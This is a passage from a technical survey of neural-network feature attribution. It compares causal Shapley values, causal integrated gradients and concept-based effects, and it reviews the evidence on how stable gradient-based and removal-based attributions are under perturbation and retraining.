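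In an ordinary feedforward network, no input depends on another, so every indirect effect is zero. Reddy and colleagues therefore add trainable connections between the inputs to match the arrows of a known causal graph, assuming there are no hidden common causes. Each round of training has two phases. In the first, the added connections stay frozen while the rest of the network trains as usual. In the second, the network receives only the features that have no causes in the graph, computes the others through the added connections, and updates all its weights. A penalty keeps the computed features close to the recorded ones. After training, they measure the effects by adapting the quadratic approximation of Chattopadhyay and colleagues so that the means and covariances reflect how an intervention on one feature affects the others.

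On synthetic data with three features, the new method's average error in the total effects was 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the original ACE method, 0.11 for IG and 0.26 for the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues. The last comparison is not quite fair because, as the paper's appendix explains, a Shapley value measures something else, an average over interventions on many sets of features. The new method also had the lowest average error on three public data sets, though on one of them, about lung cancer, its error was 0.54 against 0.56 for the next best method. For a data set of cars, the researchers drew the causal graph themselves and checked its arrows by asking GPT-3.5. The "true" effects there come from an adjustment formula rather than experiments, so a mistake in the assumed graph could easily go unnoticed.

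Only one test, on the synthetic data, measures indirect effects separately, although they are the point of the method. The method performs about as well as causal Shapley values, with an error of 1.67 against their 1.72 by one measure and 2.86 against 2.80 by another. The errors reported for one of the three features are also hard to reconcile. That feature affects the outcome only through the other two, so its total and indirect effects are identical, yet the error is 0.04 for the total effect and 3.09 for the indirect one. Either the two tables use different scales or large errors in the direct and indirect parts cancel out.

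### Shapley values that follow a causal graph

Heskes and colleagues leave the network as it is and change the rule for missing features. Their causal Shapley values use

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

The intervention here applies to the real features, unlike in the version of Janzing and colleagues, so the missing features change if the kept ones cause them. In the chain, if the regulator is added first, it contributes 2 and the target contributes 3. If the target is added first, it contributes 5 and the regulator contributes nothing, because the target is already fixed. Averaging over the two orders gives causal Shapley values of 1 for the regulator and 4 for the target.

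Each contribution splits into a direct part, which comes from changing the feature while the missing features keep their distribution, and an indirect part, which comes from the resulting shift in that distribution. The indirect part is measured from where the direct part ends, so the two always add up to the whole contribution, even when features interact.

Rozenfeld's argument starts from order-based values, in which known causes always join before their effects. Frye, Rowat and Feige had already proposed these values in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019). They use conditional removal and drop the condition that features with equal contributions get equal scores. In the chain, the regulator always joins first, so the scores are 2 and 3.

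The same correlation between the two genes could also have arisen in other ways. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal explanations that all fit the same data. For the cell above, their formulas give these scores for $(x_1, x_2)$:

| Link between the genes | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (0, 5) | (1, 4) | (2, 3) | (1, 4) |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (0, 5) | (1, 4) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
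| Hidden common cause | (0, 5) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Each affects the other | (0, 5) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

The values in the first two columns are the same in every row because neither method uses the causal graph. Asymmetric values use it, but they cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence. In the third row they give $x_1$ a score of 1, although setting $x_1$ would change nothing.

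When $x_1$ does cause $x_2$, the choice between (1, 4) and (2, 3) is less obvious. Heskes and colleagues think asymmetric scores may be preferable when there is a clear order in time, because people tend to blame the first cause in a sequence. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* requires a score to isolate a feature's exogenous influence, meaning what it contributes beyond the influence of its own causes. By that standard, $x_2$ should get 3, the size of its noise.

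For the bicycle rentals from earlier, a tree-based model predicted 6,117 rentals on 10 October 2012 and 6,241 on 3 December 2012. The temperature in Washington was about 13 °C on both days. Shapley values with interventional removal gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, based on temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values mostly credited the season. Causal Shapley values credited both temperature and season, so they could reflect that 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December.

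A user can compute causal Shapley values without a complete graph by sorting the features into groups, ordering the groups from causes to effects, and saying whether the features within each group are correlated through a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. The software described in *shapr* (2025) takes these inputs. If all the features form one group, the method reduces to interventional removal when they share a hidden common cause and to conditional removal when they affect one another. For someone who wants to explain real features, choosing between those two rules therefore means making a claim about why the features are correlated.

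Asymmetric values need only the ordering, but they can change abruptly when the ordering changes. Suppose a network takes two independent fair coins as inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them shows heads. When the output is 1, each coin scores 1/4. If the user then adds an arrow of strength zero from the first coin to the second, the first coin must join first. This leaves the expected output at 1/2, so the first coin scores 0 and the second scores 1/2. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each, because an arrow of strength zero doesn't change the result of any intervention.

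The ordering can also change which feature scores highest. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the eight other features. Sex had a fairly small score under conditional removal but the largest asymmetric score, about 3% of the network's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. Both analyses used the same network. As with race and neighbourhood in the lending example, the larger score therefore doesn't show that the network relies heavily on the sex column itself.

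### Integrated gradients with a causal graph

The cost of exact Shapley values doubles with every added feature, and gene data have thousands of features. Michiels and colleagues pursue a similar goal with gradients. Their method, causal integrated gradients (CIG), treats each feature as a prediction from its causes plus a remainder:

$$x_i = c_i(\text{causes of } x_i) + h_i(\alpha)$$

As in ordinary IG, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path from baseline to input. The chain rule then passes credit for the predicted part of a feature's movement up to its causes:

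$$R_i = \underbrace{\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The sum runs over the features $x_j$ that $x_i$ directly causes. The partial derivative $\partial x_i/\partial\alpha$ measures only how the remainder changes with $\alpha$, while $dx_i/d\alpha$ measures the feature's total change.

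With a baseline of zero, the regulator in the chain changes by 1 and the target by 5. The regulator predicts 2 units of the target's change, leaving 3. Since the output rises one for one with the target, the target scores 3 and the regulator scores 2, all of it indirectly through the target. IG gives the target 5 and the regulator 0.

Michiels and colleagues' method evaluates the network at points on the same straight line as IG, and so uses the same gradients, although they describe it as routing the path along the causal graph. The graph changes only how the method divides credit among the features. The scores therefore add up to the change in output whatever graph the user supplies, so completeness is not evidence that the graph is right.

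In practice the functions $c_i$ are unknown, so a surrogate model has to learn them by predicting each feature from its causes. Michiels and colleagues use a surrogate that fits a flexible curve for each cause and adds the curves together. This is fast when most genes have few regulators, but it misses interactions between regulators. Any other differentiable model could replace it.

The basic formula passes credit back along only one arrow. In a chain of three genes where the network uses only the last, the middle gene would get the indirect credit and the first would get none. An extended version follows two arrows, and the same approach works for longer chains.

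CIG shows that "gradient-based" and "causal" are not opposites. While the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_1$ concerns only the number fed into the network, the chain rule gives the effect of a small intervention on the gene itself:

$$\frac{df}{dx_1} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1} = 0 + 1 \cdot 2 = 2$$

Every term here is a derivative. The second term, which comes from the causal graph, captures the indirect effect. The average causal effect (ACE) does not include this term.

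### Tests on simulated and real genes

Michiels and colleagues first generated random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features. As a reference, they used the known causal model to compute the effect of setting a feature to its actual value instead of the baseline value, given the actual values of the other root features (those without causes in the graph). For root features, CIG's ranking matched the reference almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values matched it nearly as well, and IG and conditional Shapley values did much worse. CIG took minutes, while causal Shapley values took hours.

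This benchmark suits CIG in several ways. The model to explain was a linear regression, so its gradients were constant. From 464 features upwards, the Shapley methods ran with far fewer samples to save time. Root features are also where CIG and the reference should agree. In the two-gene chain, the regulator's value is 2 under both, but the target's is 5 under the reference and 3 under CIG, because CIG credits the target only with what the regulator does not predict. CIG still came first when the comparison included all features, and it did nearly as well with a learned surrogate as with the true functions.

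Suppose the output is $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1$ completely determines $x_2$. CIG gives $x_2$ a score of zero, even though blocking the second gene would lower the output. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates credit on root features and may undervalue intermediate ones, which matters if an intermediate gene is easier to treat.

The second test used Dyngen, a program that simulates gene activity in single cells. A neural network used the activity of about 2,400 genes to estimate how far each cell had developed. The test measured how well each attribution method ranked the transcription factors that drive the simulation above the other genes. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, CIG scored about 98, ahead of IG and the other methods tested. The comparison excluded causal Shapley values because they would have taken too long to compute.

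Michiels and colleagues checked whether CIG favors genes at the top of the graph simply because it moves credit upward. The graph is the same for every cell, but different transcription factors drive different stages of development. CIG ranked the right factors significantly above other genes in all six transitions between stages, while DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, did so in two and IG in none. CIG must therefore draw on each cell's own data, although a ranking by position in the graph alone would have been a useful comparison.

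The third test used a network trained to tell whether real blood cells had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. The graph came from OmniPath, a database of known interactions between genes and proteins. CIG ranked transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than IG and DeepSHAP did. But another algorithm produced the list of responsive factors by inferring regulation from the cells' gene activity, so the result is agreement between two computational methods rather than experimental confirmation.

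CIG was worse at finding the genes whose activity differed most reliably between treated and untreated cells. Depending on the cell type, 34% to 52% of its top ten genes were in this group, compared with 94% to 100% for the other two methods. Michiels and colleagues argue that this is expected because regulators often change little while their targets change a lot. Their explanation is plausible, and it means the better method depends on whether a biologist wants markers of the response or candidates for its cause.

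### What happens when the graph is wrong

All these methods require someone to supply a causal graph or at least an ordering. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that a valid graph is usually hard to obtain and often takes expert knowledge. Even a good database may not fit the required format. CIG doesn't allow loops, but genes regulate one another in loops, so Michiels and colleagues had to delete 399 of the 12,136 arrows they had selected from the OmniPath database.

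In the two-gene chain, errors in the user's causal graph directly change the scores. If the user reverses the arrow, the regulator's CIG score drops from 2 to 0 and the target's rises to 5. If the two genes only share a hidden regulator but the user draws an arrow between them, the first gene gets 2 units of credit for an influence it doesn't have.

Michiels and colleagues measured the damage in the Dyngen simulation by corrupting the arrows among the genes that drive development:

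| Share of arrows corrupted | Removed | Reversed | Added at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

The score with the correct graph was 97.8. Reversed arrows did the most harm, and added arrows did almost none, probably because a random extra arrow usually connects unrelated genes and the surrogate learns to ignore it. Arrows added by mistaken experts may do more harm, because experts are more likely to draw a false arrow between genes that are correlated. The surrogate would then learn the correlation and assign credit along the false arrow.

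Leaving a cause out of the graph can also make the estimates less accurate. In a separate synthetic test, removing one of a feature's two causes from the graph raised the typical error in the remaining indirect effects from about 29% to between 74% and 79%. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* warns that Shapley values for real outcomes are also sensitive to mistakes in the graph, and that errors in the model of the features can carry over to the scores.

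*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by learning the graph from data. But the four explanations in the table of Shapley values fit the same data equally well, so learning the graph requires further assumptions. The method also weights each feature by its estimated causal effect on the target, and a feature with no causal path to the target gets an attribution of zero. If a network relied on ice cream sales to predict drownings, ice cream sales would still get zero, which would hide the network's mistake.

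The scores should be somewhat sensitive to the graph. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out that they ought to change if editing the graph substantially alters which features can come first. But a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell how much of them comes from the network and how much from the graph.

The clearest example is the regulator in the chain, which gets credit from CIG and causal Shapley values even though the network's output does not depend on it. Michiels and colleagues intend this and say their method is not meant for debugging a model. A developer who wants to know which columns the network uses needs ordinary IG or interventional removal.

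### Concepts that cause pixels

*cc-Shapley* explains that a causal graph assumes each variable has the same meaning throughout the data. The top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a wall in the next, so arrows between pixels would make little sense. A causal graph for images needs variables for the things in the scene, since those are the causes of interest.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, therefore place concepts such as "car" or "night" upstream of the image. The concepts and some noise produce the pixels, and the pixels determine the classifier's output. The causal concept effect of $C$ is the ordinary average causal effect of a cause that is either present or absent, with the concept as the cause:

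$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

Suppose most photographs with bicycles also contain cars, but the classifier does not use the cars to recognise bicycles. Photographs with cars will then get higher bicycle scores on average, but editing out the cars would not change the scores, so the concept effect of "car" is zero.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on simple images of a single bar whose colour they could change exactly. The classifier had to tell horizontal from vertical bars, and colour was correlated with orientation to varying degrees. They compared the true concept effect with the difference between the average outputs for the two colours, and with TCAV, a 2018 method by Been Kim and colleagues that represents a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations.

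| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect | Plain difference | TCAV | Estimate from generated pairs | Estimate from edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the classifier ignored colour, but both comparison methods gave it a substantial score. TCAV's score of 0.76 is misleading for a colour that has no effect. The exact size of the gap to TCAV means little, though, because a TCAV score is the share of images for which moving in the concept's direction raises the output, not a difference in output.

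Nobody can change a concept this cleanly in real photographs. Goyal and colleagues use a variational autoencoder that generates images from a class label, a concept label and random numbers. They estimate the concept's effect in two ways. The first generates pairs of images that differ only in the concept label. The second encodes an existing image and generates a version with the concept switched. The first came close to the true effect for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers with a pasted object, where it gave 0.65 against a true 0.69. The second gave 0.35 for those photographs, though it is the only one of the two that can explain the classifier's output for a particular photograph.

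The generator learns from the same biased images as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that a meaningless concept has an effect near zero, and in their test on coloured digits the estimated effect was 0.003. An estimate can pass this check and still be wrong. For photographs of faces, they did not know the true effect, so they used a second generative model as the reference, which could share the first one's errors.

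The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. Removing only the bicycle from a street scene leaves its rider sitting in mid-air. If the classifier also responds to riders, the result omits part of what would happen if the bicycle had never been there.

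## How stable input attributions are

An explanation is hard to trust if adding a little noise to a photograph, retraining the network or rerunning the software changes it completely. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) distinguishes robustness to changes in the input, the model and the method's settings, which include the baseline and the number of random samples. A method can be stable in one of these senses and unstable in another. In the product example, the ACE of $a = 3$ stays at −100 however much $b$ changes, but one unusual record in the data moved it to −350. The plain gradient has no baseline and uses no random samples, yet it can change abruptly with the input.

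Stability alone doesn't make an attribution method useful. A method that gives every pixel a score of 1 is stable in every sense but explains nothing. ACE has the same problem for the function $(a - 5)(b - 50)$, where it is zero at every input. An unstable score can also be correct if the network behaves differently at two nearby inputs.

### Demonstrations that gradients are fragile

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly and searched for tiny changes that would alter the explanation but not the label. They tested the plain gradient, IG and DeepLIFT, a method related to IG that passes differences from a reference input back through the layers. Their attacks took up to 300 small steps, each chosen to change the attribution map as much as possible, and changed no pixel by more than 8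 brightness levels. In one case, the classifier still recognised a truck, but the highlighted area of the map shifted to a cloud above it. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

Random noise also changed which pixels scored highest. With each of the three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 when every pixel moved up or down by 8 levels at random. However, Ghorbani and colleagues add in an appendix that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, so much of the turnover was presumably between neighbouring pixels.

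Their explanation uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. If the input changes by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$. A linear function's second derivatives are all zero, so its gradient never changes. The simplest function whose gradient can be attacked is $g(w^T x)$, a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the weighted sum by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If $w$ has length 1 and $d$ entries of equal size, the sum of absolute values is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Many imperceptible changes can therefore add up to a large one. Consistent with this, the small images of the CIFAR-10 data set were harder to attack than the larger ImageNet photographs.

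*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can even choose the new map. An almost invisible change to a photograph of a dog made its explanation look like that of a cat photograph. The attack minimises the distance between the altered image's map and the chosen one, plus a penalty for changing the network's output. It worked for six gradient and propagation methods, and the outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

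Their geometric account starts from the surface of all inputs that give the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient in a new direction. For two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface, they prove that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

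where $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby and $d_g$ is the distance along the surface. The second bound is for networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose corner gets sharper as $\beta$ grows, and $C$ depends on the weights. This suggests a remedy. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with a gently curved softplus when computing explanations, which largely restored the original maps and made new attacks harder.

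Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that shifting the input can change attributions even when the classifications stay the same. They built two networks that classify MNIST digits identically. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1. The other takes the same values shifted to between −1 and 0, with its biases adjusted to cancel the shift. The gradient multiplied by the input gave different maps for the two networks, and so did IG with an all-zero baseline. IG with a black baseline gave the same maps for both, because the value for black shifts with the other pixel values, but its maps differed when they added a checkered pattern instead of a uniform shift.

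The plain gradient gave identical maps for both networks, so the experiment is better evidence about baselines than about derivatives. It doesn't show that the values of other inputs bias each feature's score, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite it as evidence for this. For a linear function, the gradient times the input gives feature $i$ the score $w_ix_i$, which fails the shift test even though it doesn't depend on any other feature.

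Ghorbani and colleagues note that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after their perturbation, and that the two maps differ because the network itself behaves differently at the two inputs. None of these three papers tested Shapley values or ACE, so they show that gradients can be unstable but not that interventional attributions are more stable.

### A function with small ripples

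The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$, for $x$ between 0 and 1, illustrates why interventional scores might be steadier. Its graph is a straight line with ripples too small to see at normal scale, but the ripples are steep enough that the derivative, $1 + \cos(100x)$, swings between 0 and 2.

| | $x = 0$ | $x = 0.0314$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.031 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| ACE | −0.500 | −0.469 |
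| IG from baseline 0 | 0 | 0.031 |

A step of 0.0314 takes the gradient from its highest value to its lowest, while the average causal effect (ACE) changes by 0.031. These numbers are not quite comparable, since a gradient is a rate and an ACE is a difference between outputs. But the gradient falls by twice its average value of 1, while the ACE moves by only about 3% of its range. Finer ripples can make this contrast arbitrarily large, because the gradient of $x + \epsilon\sin(x/\epsilon)$ falls from 2 to 0 over a distance of $\pi\epsilon$, however small $\epsilon$ is.

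Both scores are accurate. The output is almost flat around $x = 0.0314$, so the gradient is the right score for estimating the effect of a change of 0.001 there, but not the effect of a change of 0.5.

IG is as stable as ACE in this example, although it is a gradient-based method. With one input, adding up the derivatives between baseline and input gives the difference between the outputs at those two points. Much of the stability here therefore comes from averaging, which doesn't require a causal model.

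With two inputs, averaging the derivative along a line can still give unstable scores. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 0.01\sin(100(x_1 - x_2))$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$. Its output always stays within 0.01 of zero. Along the line to $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is always 1 and IG's scores are $(1, -1)$. Along the line to $(1, 1.0314)$, the derivative falls from 1 to −1 and averages zero, so the scores are $(0, 0)$. Changing $x_2$ by only 0.0314 therefore removes two scores that were 100 times larger than the function's largest output. Interventional Shapley values and ACEs cannot exceed 0.02 here, because each is a difference between average outputs or an average of such differences. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that IG is stable only under assumptions about the smoothness of the network.

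### What guarantees stable Shapley values

In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) work out when attribution methods that remove features are stable. Their results cover Shapley values and simpler scores such as leave-one-out, the drop in output when one feature is missing. They consider interventional, conditional and baseline removal, the last of which replaces missing features with fixed values.

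The guarantee depends on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest rate at which its output can change per unit change of the input:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

Their Theorem 1 limits how far the list of scores $\phi$ can move when the input changes from $x$ to $x'$. For $d$ features,

$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f, x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\; C\,\|x - x'\|_2, \qquad C = \begin{cases} L & \text{baseline or interventional removal} \\ L + 2BM & \text{conditional removal} \end{cases}$$

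Here $B$ is the largest absolute value of the output, and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes as the kept features change. The factor is $2\sqrt{d}$ for Shapley values and leave-one-out, and $\sqrt{d}$ for RISE, which averages the output over all sets containing a feature.

The proof for interventional removal begins with $v(S)$, the average output when only the features in $S$ are kept. The missing features have the same distribution for both inputs, so we can fill them in with the same values and compare the outputs draw by draw. Each pair of outputs differs by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs, so the averages do too.

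A feature's Shapley value is an average of differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. In the worst case, the two terms move in opposite directions, so their difference can change by twice as much as either term can alone. If all $d$ scores change by the maximum amount, the Euclidean length of the change in the score vector is $\sqrt{d}$ times that amount. This argument doesn't use derivatives.

Conditional removal needs a further step because changing a kept feature also changes the distribution of the missing ones. Lin and colleagues measure that change by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. The average of an output between $-B$ and $B$ can change by up to $2B$ times this distance. $M$ is the largest total variation distance per unit change in the kept features.

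Suppose a network outputs 1 for people who draw a pension and 0 for everyone else, and doesn't use their age. Half the people in the data are over 65. Of these, 90% draw a pension, compared with 10% of the younger half. When someone without a pension turns 65, the conditional Shapley value of their age jumps from −0.2 to 0.2, because being under 65 suggests that a person has no pension and being over 65 suggests that they have one. The interventional score of age is zero both before and after the birthday.

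For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues give a formula for a valid $M$. With two standardised features, the formula gives 0 if they are independent, 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.9 and 5.0 at 0.99. A classifier outputs a probability, so $B = 1$. At a correlation of 0.99, conditional removal then adds about 10 to the constant.

A similar guarantee for the plain gradient requires the gradient to have a Lipschitz constant. The rippled function has a Lipschitz constant of 2, but its gradient's constant is 100. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so the gradient has no Lipschitz constant, although the network's output does.

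This is a theoretical advantage for removal, but it concerns worst cases. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $2\sqrt{d}$ is about 776, and $L$ can be large too. Very unstable scores can still satisfy such a loose guarantee, so we can't use it to tell which method is steadier on a particular network.

### ACE and its estimator

The same argument gives a tighter bound for the exact ACE. The baseline of feature $i$ does not depend on the input being explained, so it cancels when we compare two values $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$:

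$$|\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha) - \mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha')| = \big|\mathbb{E}[f(\alpha, X_{-i}) - f(\alpha', X_{-i})]\big| \le L\,|\alpha - \alpha'|$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the other features. Taken together, the ACEs of all features move by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs, without the factor $2\sqrt{d}$. They avoid it because the score of one feature never responds to the values of the others, which is also why ACE misses interactions.

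The bound also holds if we estimate ACE by averaging the output over a fixed set of data rows, the simple method that Chattopadhyay and colleagues rejected. It does not hold for their Taylor estimator, which adds a correction based on second derivatives. That estimate is stable only if the second derivatives change slowly, which is a stronger condition than the one for a stable gradient.

Suppose the network applies the rippled function to a sum, so that its output is $s + 0.01\sin(100s)$ with $s = x_1 + x_2$, and $x_2$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting $x_1$ to $\alpha$ gives an average output of almost exactly $\alpha$, because the ripples cancel over the many values of $x_2$. The Taylor estimate is

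$$\alpha + 0.01\sin(100\alpha) - 50\sin(100\alpha)$$

Between $\alpha = 0.016$ and $\alpha = 0.047$, the estimate rises from about −50 to about 50, while the true value rises by 0.031. The polynomial that Chattopadhyay and colleagues fit afterwards might smooth out some of this jump, but it would be fitted to badly wrong estimates.

In a ReLU network the second-order correction is usually zero, and the estimate then changes no faster than the output does. When the correction isn't zero, the estimate can be far off, because the method computes second derivatives from two tiny steps. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, with $x_2$ equally likely to be −1 or 1, the mean input at $\alpha = 0$ lies exactly on the corner. With steps of $10^{-6}$, the estimate there is 500,000, while the true average output is 0.5.

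### Smoothed gradients

Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood of the input can give them the same kind of guarantee as removal. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, and that more noise makes the attributions more stable but less local.

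In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove that SmoothGrad's exact scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most $G/(2\sigma)$ when the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Here $G$ is the maximum length of the gradient. The gradient must be bounded but can change arbitrarily fast. For the rippled function, $G$ is 2. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the smoothed gradient still varies between about 0.4 and 1.6. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it is practically 1 everywhere, which describes the overall trend well but no longer shows how changing the input by 0.001 would affect the output.

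Agarwal and colleagues also connect SmoothGrad to LIME, a popular method that changes an input at random many times, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them. For a variant with normal noise and a linear model, the two methods give the same scores on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(z)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(z, f(z)), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma)$$

The left side averages derivatives, while the right side uses only the outputs at randomly changed inputs, where each change intervenes on all the features at once. When $\Sigma$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every feature and no correlations, a feature's score is its covariance with the output, divided by $\sigma^2$. A method based on derivatives and one based on interventions can therefore produce the same score with the same stability. When the input changes, a score's stability depends more on the size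 of the region it averages over than on whether the method uses derivatives.

### Changes to the model

Theorem 2 of Lin and colleagues compares the scores that two networks, $f$ and $f'$, give to the same input. For Shapley values and leave-one-out,

$$\|\phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x)\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\max_z |f(z) - f'(z)|$$

Under conditional removal, the maximum covers only inputs $z$ that can occur in the data. It covers all possible inputs under baseline and interventional removal, so baseline and interventional scores are sensitive to how a model behaves away from the data. The proof follows the same steps as before. If two outputs never differ by more than some amount, their averages over the same fill-in values can't differ by more than that amount.

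The two theorems give interventional removal the better guarantee when the input changes and conditional removal the better one when the model changes. The four coin functions from earlier illustrate the second case, since they have identical conditional scores but very different interventional ones.

The plain gradient has no such guarantee. The functions $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, so by Theorem 2 their Shapley values differ by at most 0.02, but their gradients at zero are 1 and 2.

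The theorem is most useful for small modifications, such as compressing a network so that it runs faster. Retraining is a harder case because two networks trained on the same data can be equally accurate and still differ widely on unusual inputs. This difference may partly explain why a new random seed so often changed the top-ranked SHAP feature in the 77 data sets mentioned earlier.

### Tests of the theorems

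Lin and colleagues first checked their bounds on synthetic data with four normally distributed features, two of them perfectly correlated. They trained a logistic regression and perturbed 50 test inputs in random directions. The Shapley values always changed by less than the bound in Theorem 1, and scores from conditional removal changed more than the others, as expected. But the bounds were loose. With the coefficients that generated the data, $L$ is about 1.5 and the bound for interventional removal is about 5.9 per unit of input, although a Shapley value for a probability must lie between −1 and 1. The bound for conditional removal was infinite, although the actual changes were modest.

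To test Theorem 2, Lin and colleagues compared a model with coefficients $(5, 0, 3, 1)$ to one with $(0, 5, 3, 1)$. The two models agree on all real data because the first two features are always equal. Their conditional Shapley values were nearly identical, but their Shapley values with baseline or interventional removal could differ greatly. The gap narrowed when the researchers lowered the correlation.

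Theorem 1 also suggests that training networks to have a smaller Lipschitz constant would make attributions more stable. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, encourages a smaller constant. Lin and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of weight decay on MNIST and on 11 chemical measurements of 4,898 white wines. They computed the wine attributions exactly, using all 2,048 sets of features, and estimated the MNIST attributions for patches of 4 by 4 pixels. On both datasets, networks trained with more weight decay had Shapley values that changed less when the input changed. This held under all three removal rules for the wines and under baseline removal, the only rule tested, for MNIST.

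Weight decay also tends to flatten a network's output, which could shrink all the scores and make their changes look small. But Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared attributions by correlation, which ignores their overall size. Weight decay barely reduced the accuracy of the wine and MNIST networks, although strong weight decay did reduce the accuracy of a larger network trained on photographs.

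Lin and colleagues did not test any gradient-based method on the same input changes, so their experiments are not evidence that removal is more stable than gradients. They mention earlier evidence that weight decay stabilises gradients. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies two other training-time remedies for unstable gradient maps, adversarial training and smoothing filters, but leaves open whether they would help LIME or SHAP.

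In their last test, which included gradient-based methods, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new attributions with the original ones. Stability is a fault in this test, because an attribution that explains what the network has learned should change completely. For the wine network, the correlation fell to nearly zero for removal-based methods but stayed at around 0.5 for IG and for the gradient times the input. On MNIST, the correlations for these two methods fell only slightly. A likely reason is that both multiply a gradient by the input or its distance from the baseline. Randomising the weights doesn't change either of these, so part of the attributions' stability would come from the input rather than the network.

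### Tests that favour gradients

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared both families directly and came to the opposite conclusion from the one that Theorem 1 might suggest. For each input, they searched a small neighbourhood for the point that maximises

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

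This estimates the attribution's own Lipschitz constant near $x$. On 100 MNIST digits, they tested LIME, SHAP, occlusion (which covers parts of the image and records the change in output) and four gradient or propagation methods. All were sensitive to small changes, LIME most of all. They concluded that perturbation methods were more prone to instability than gradient-based ones.

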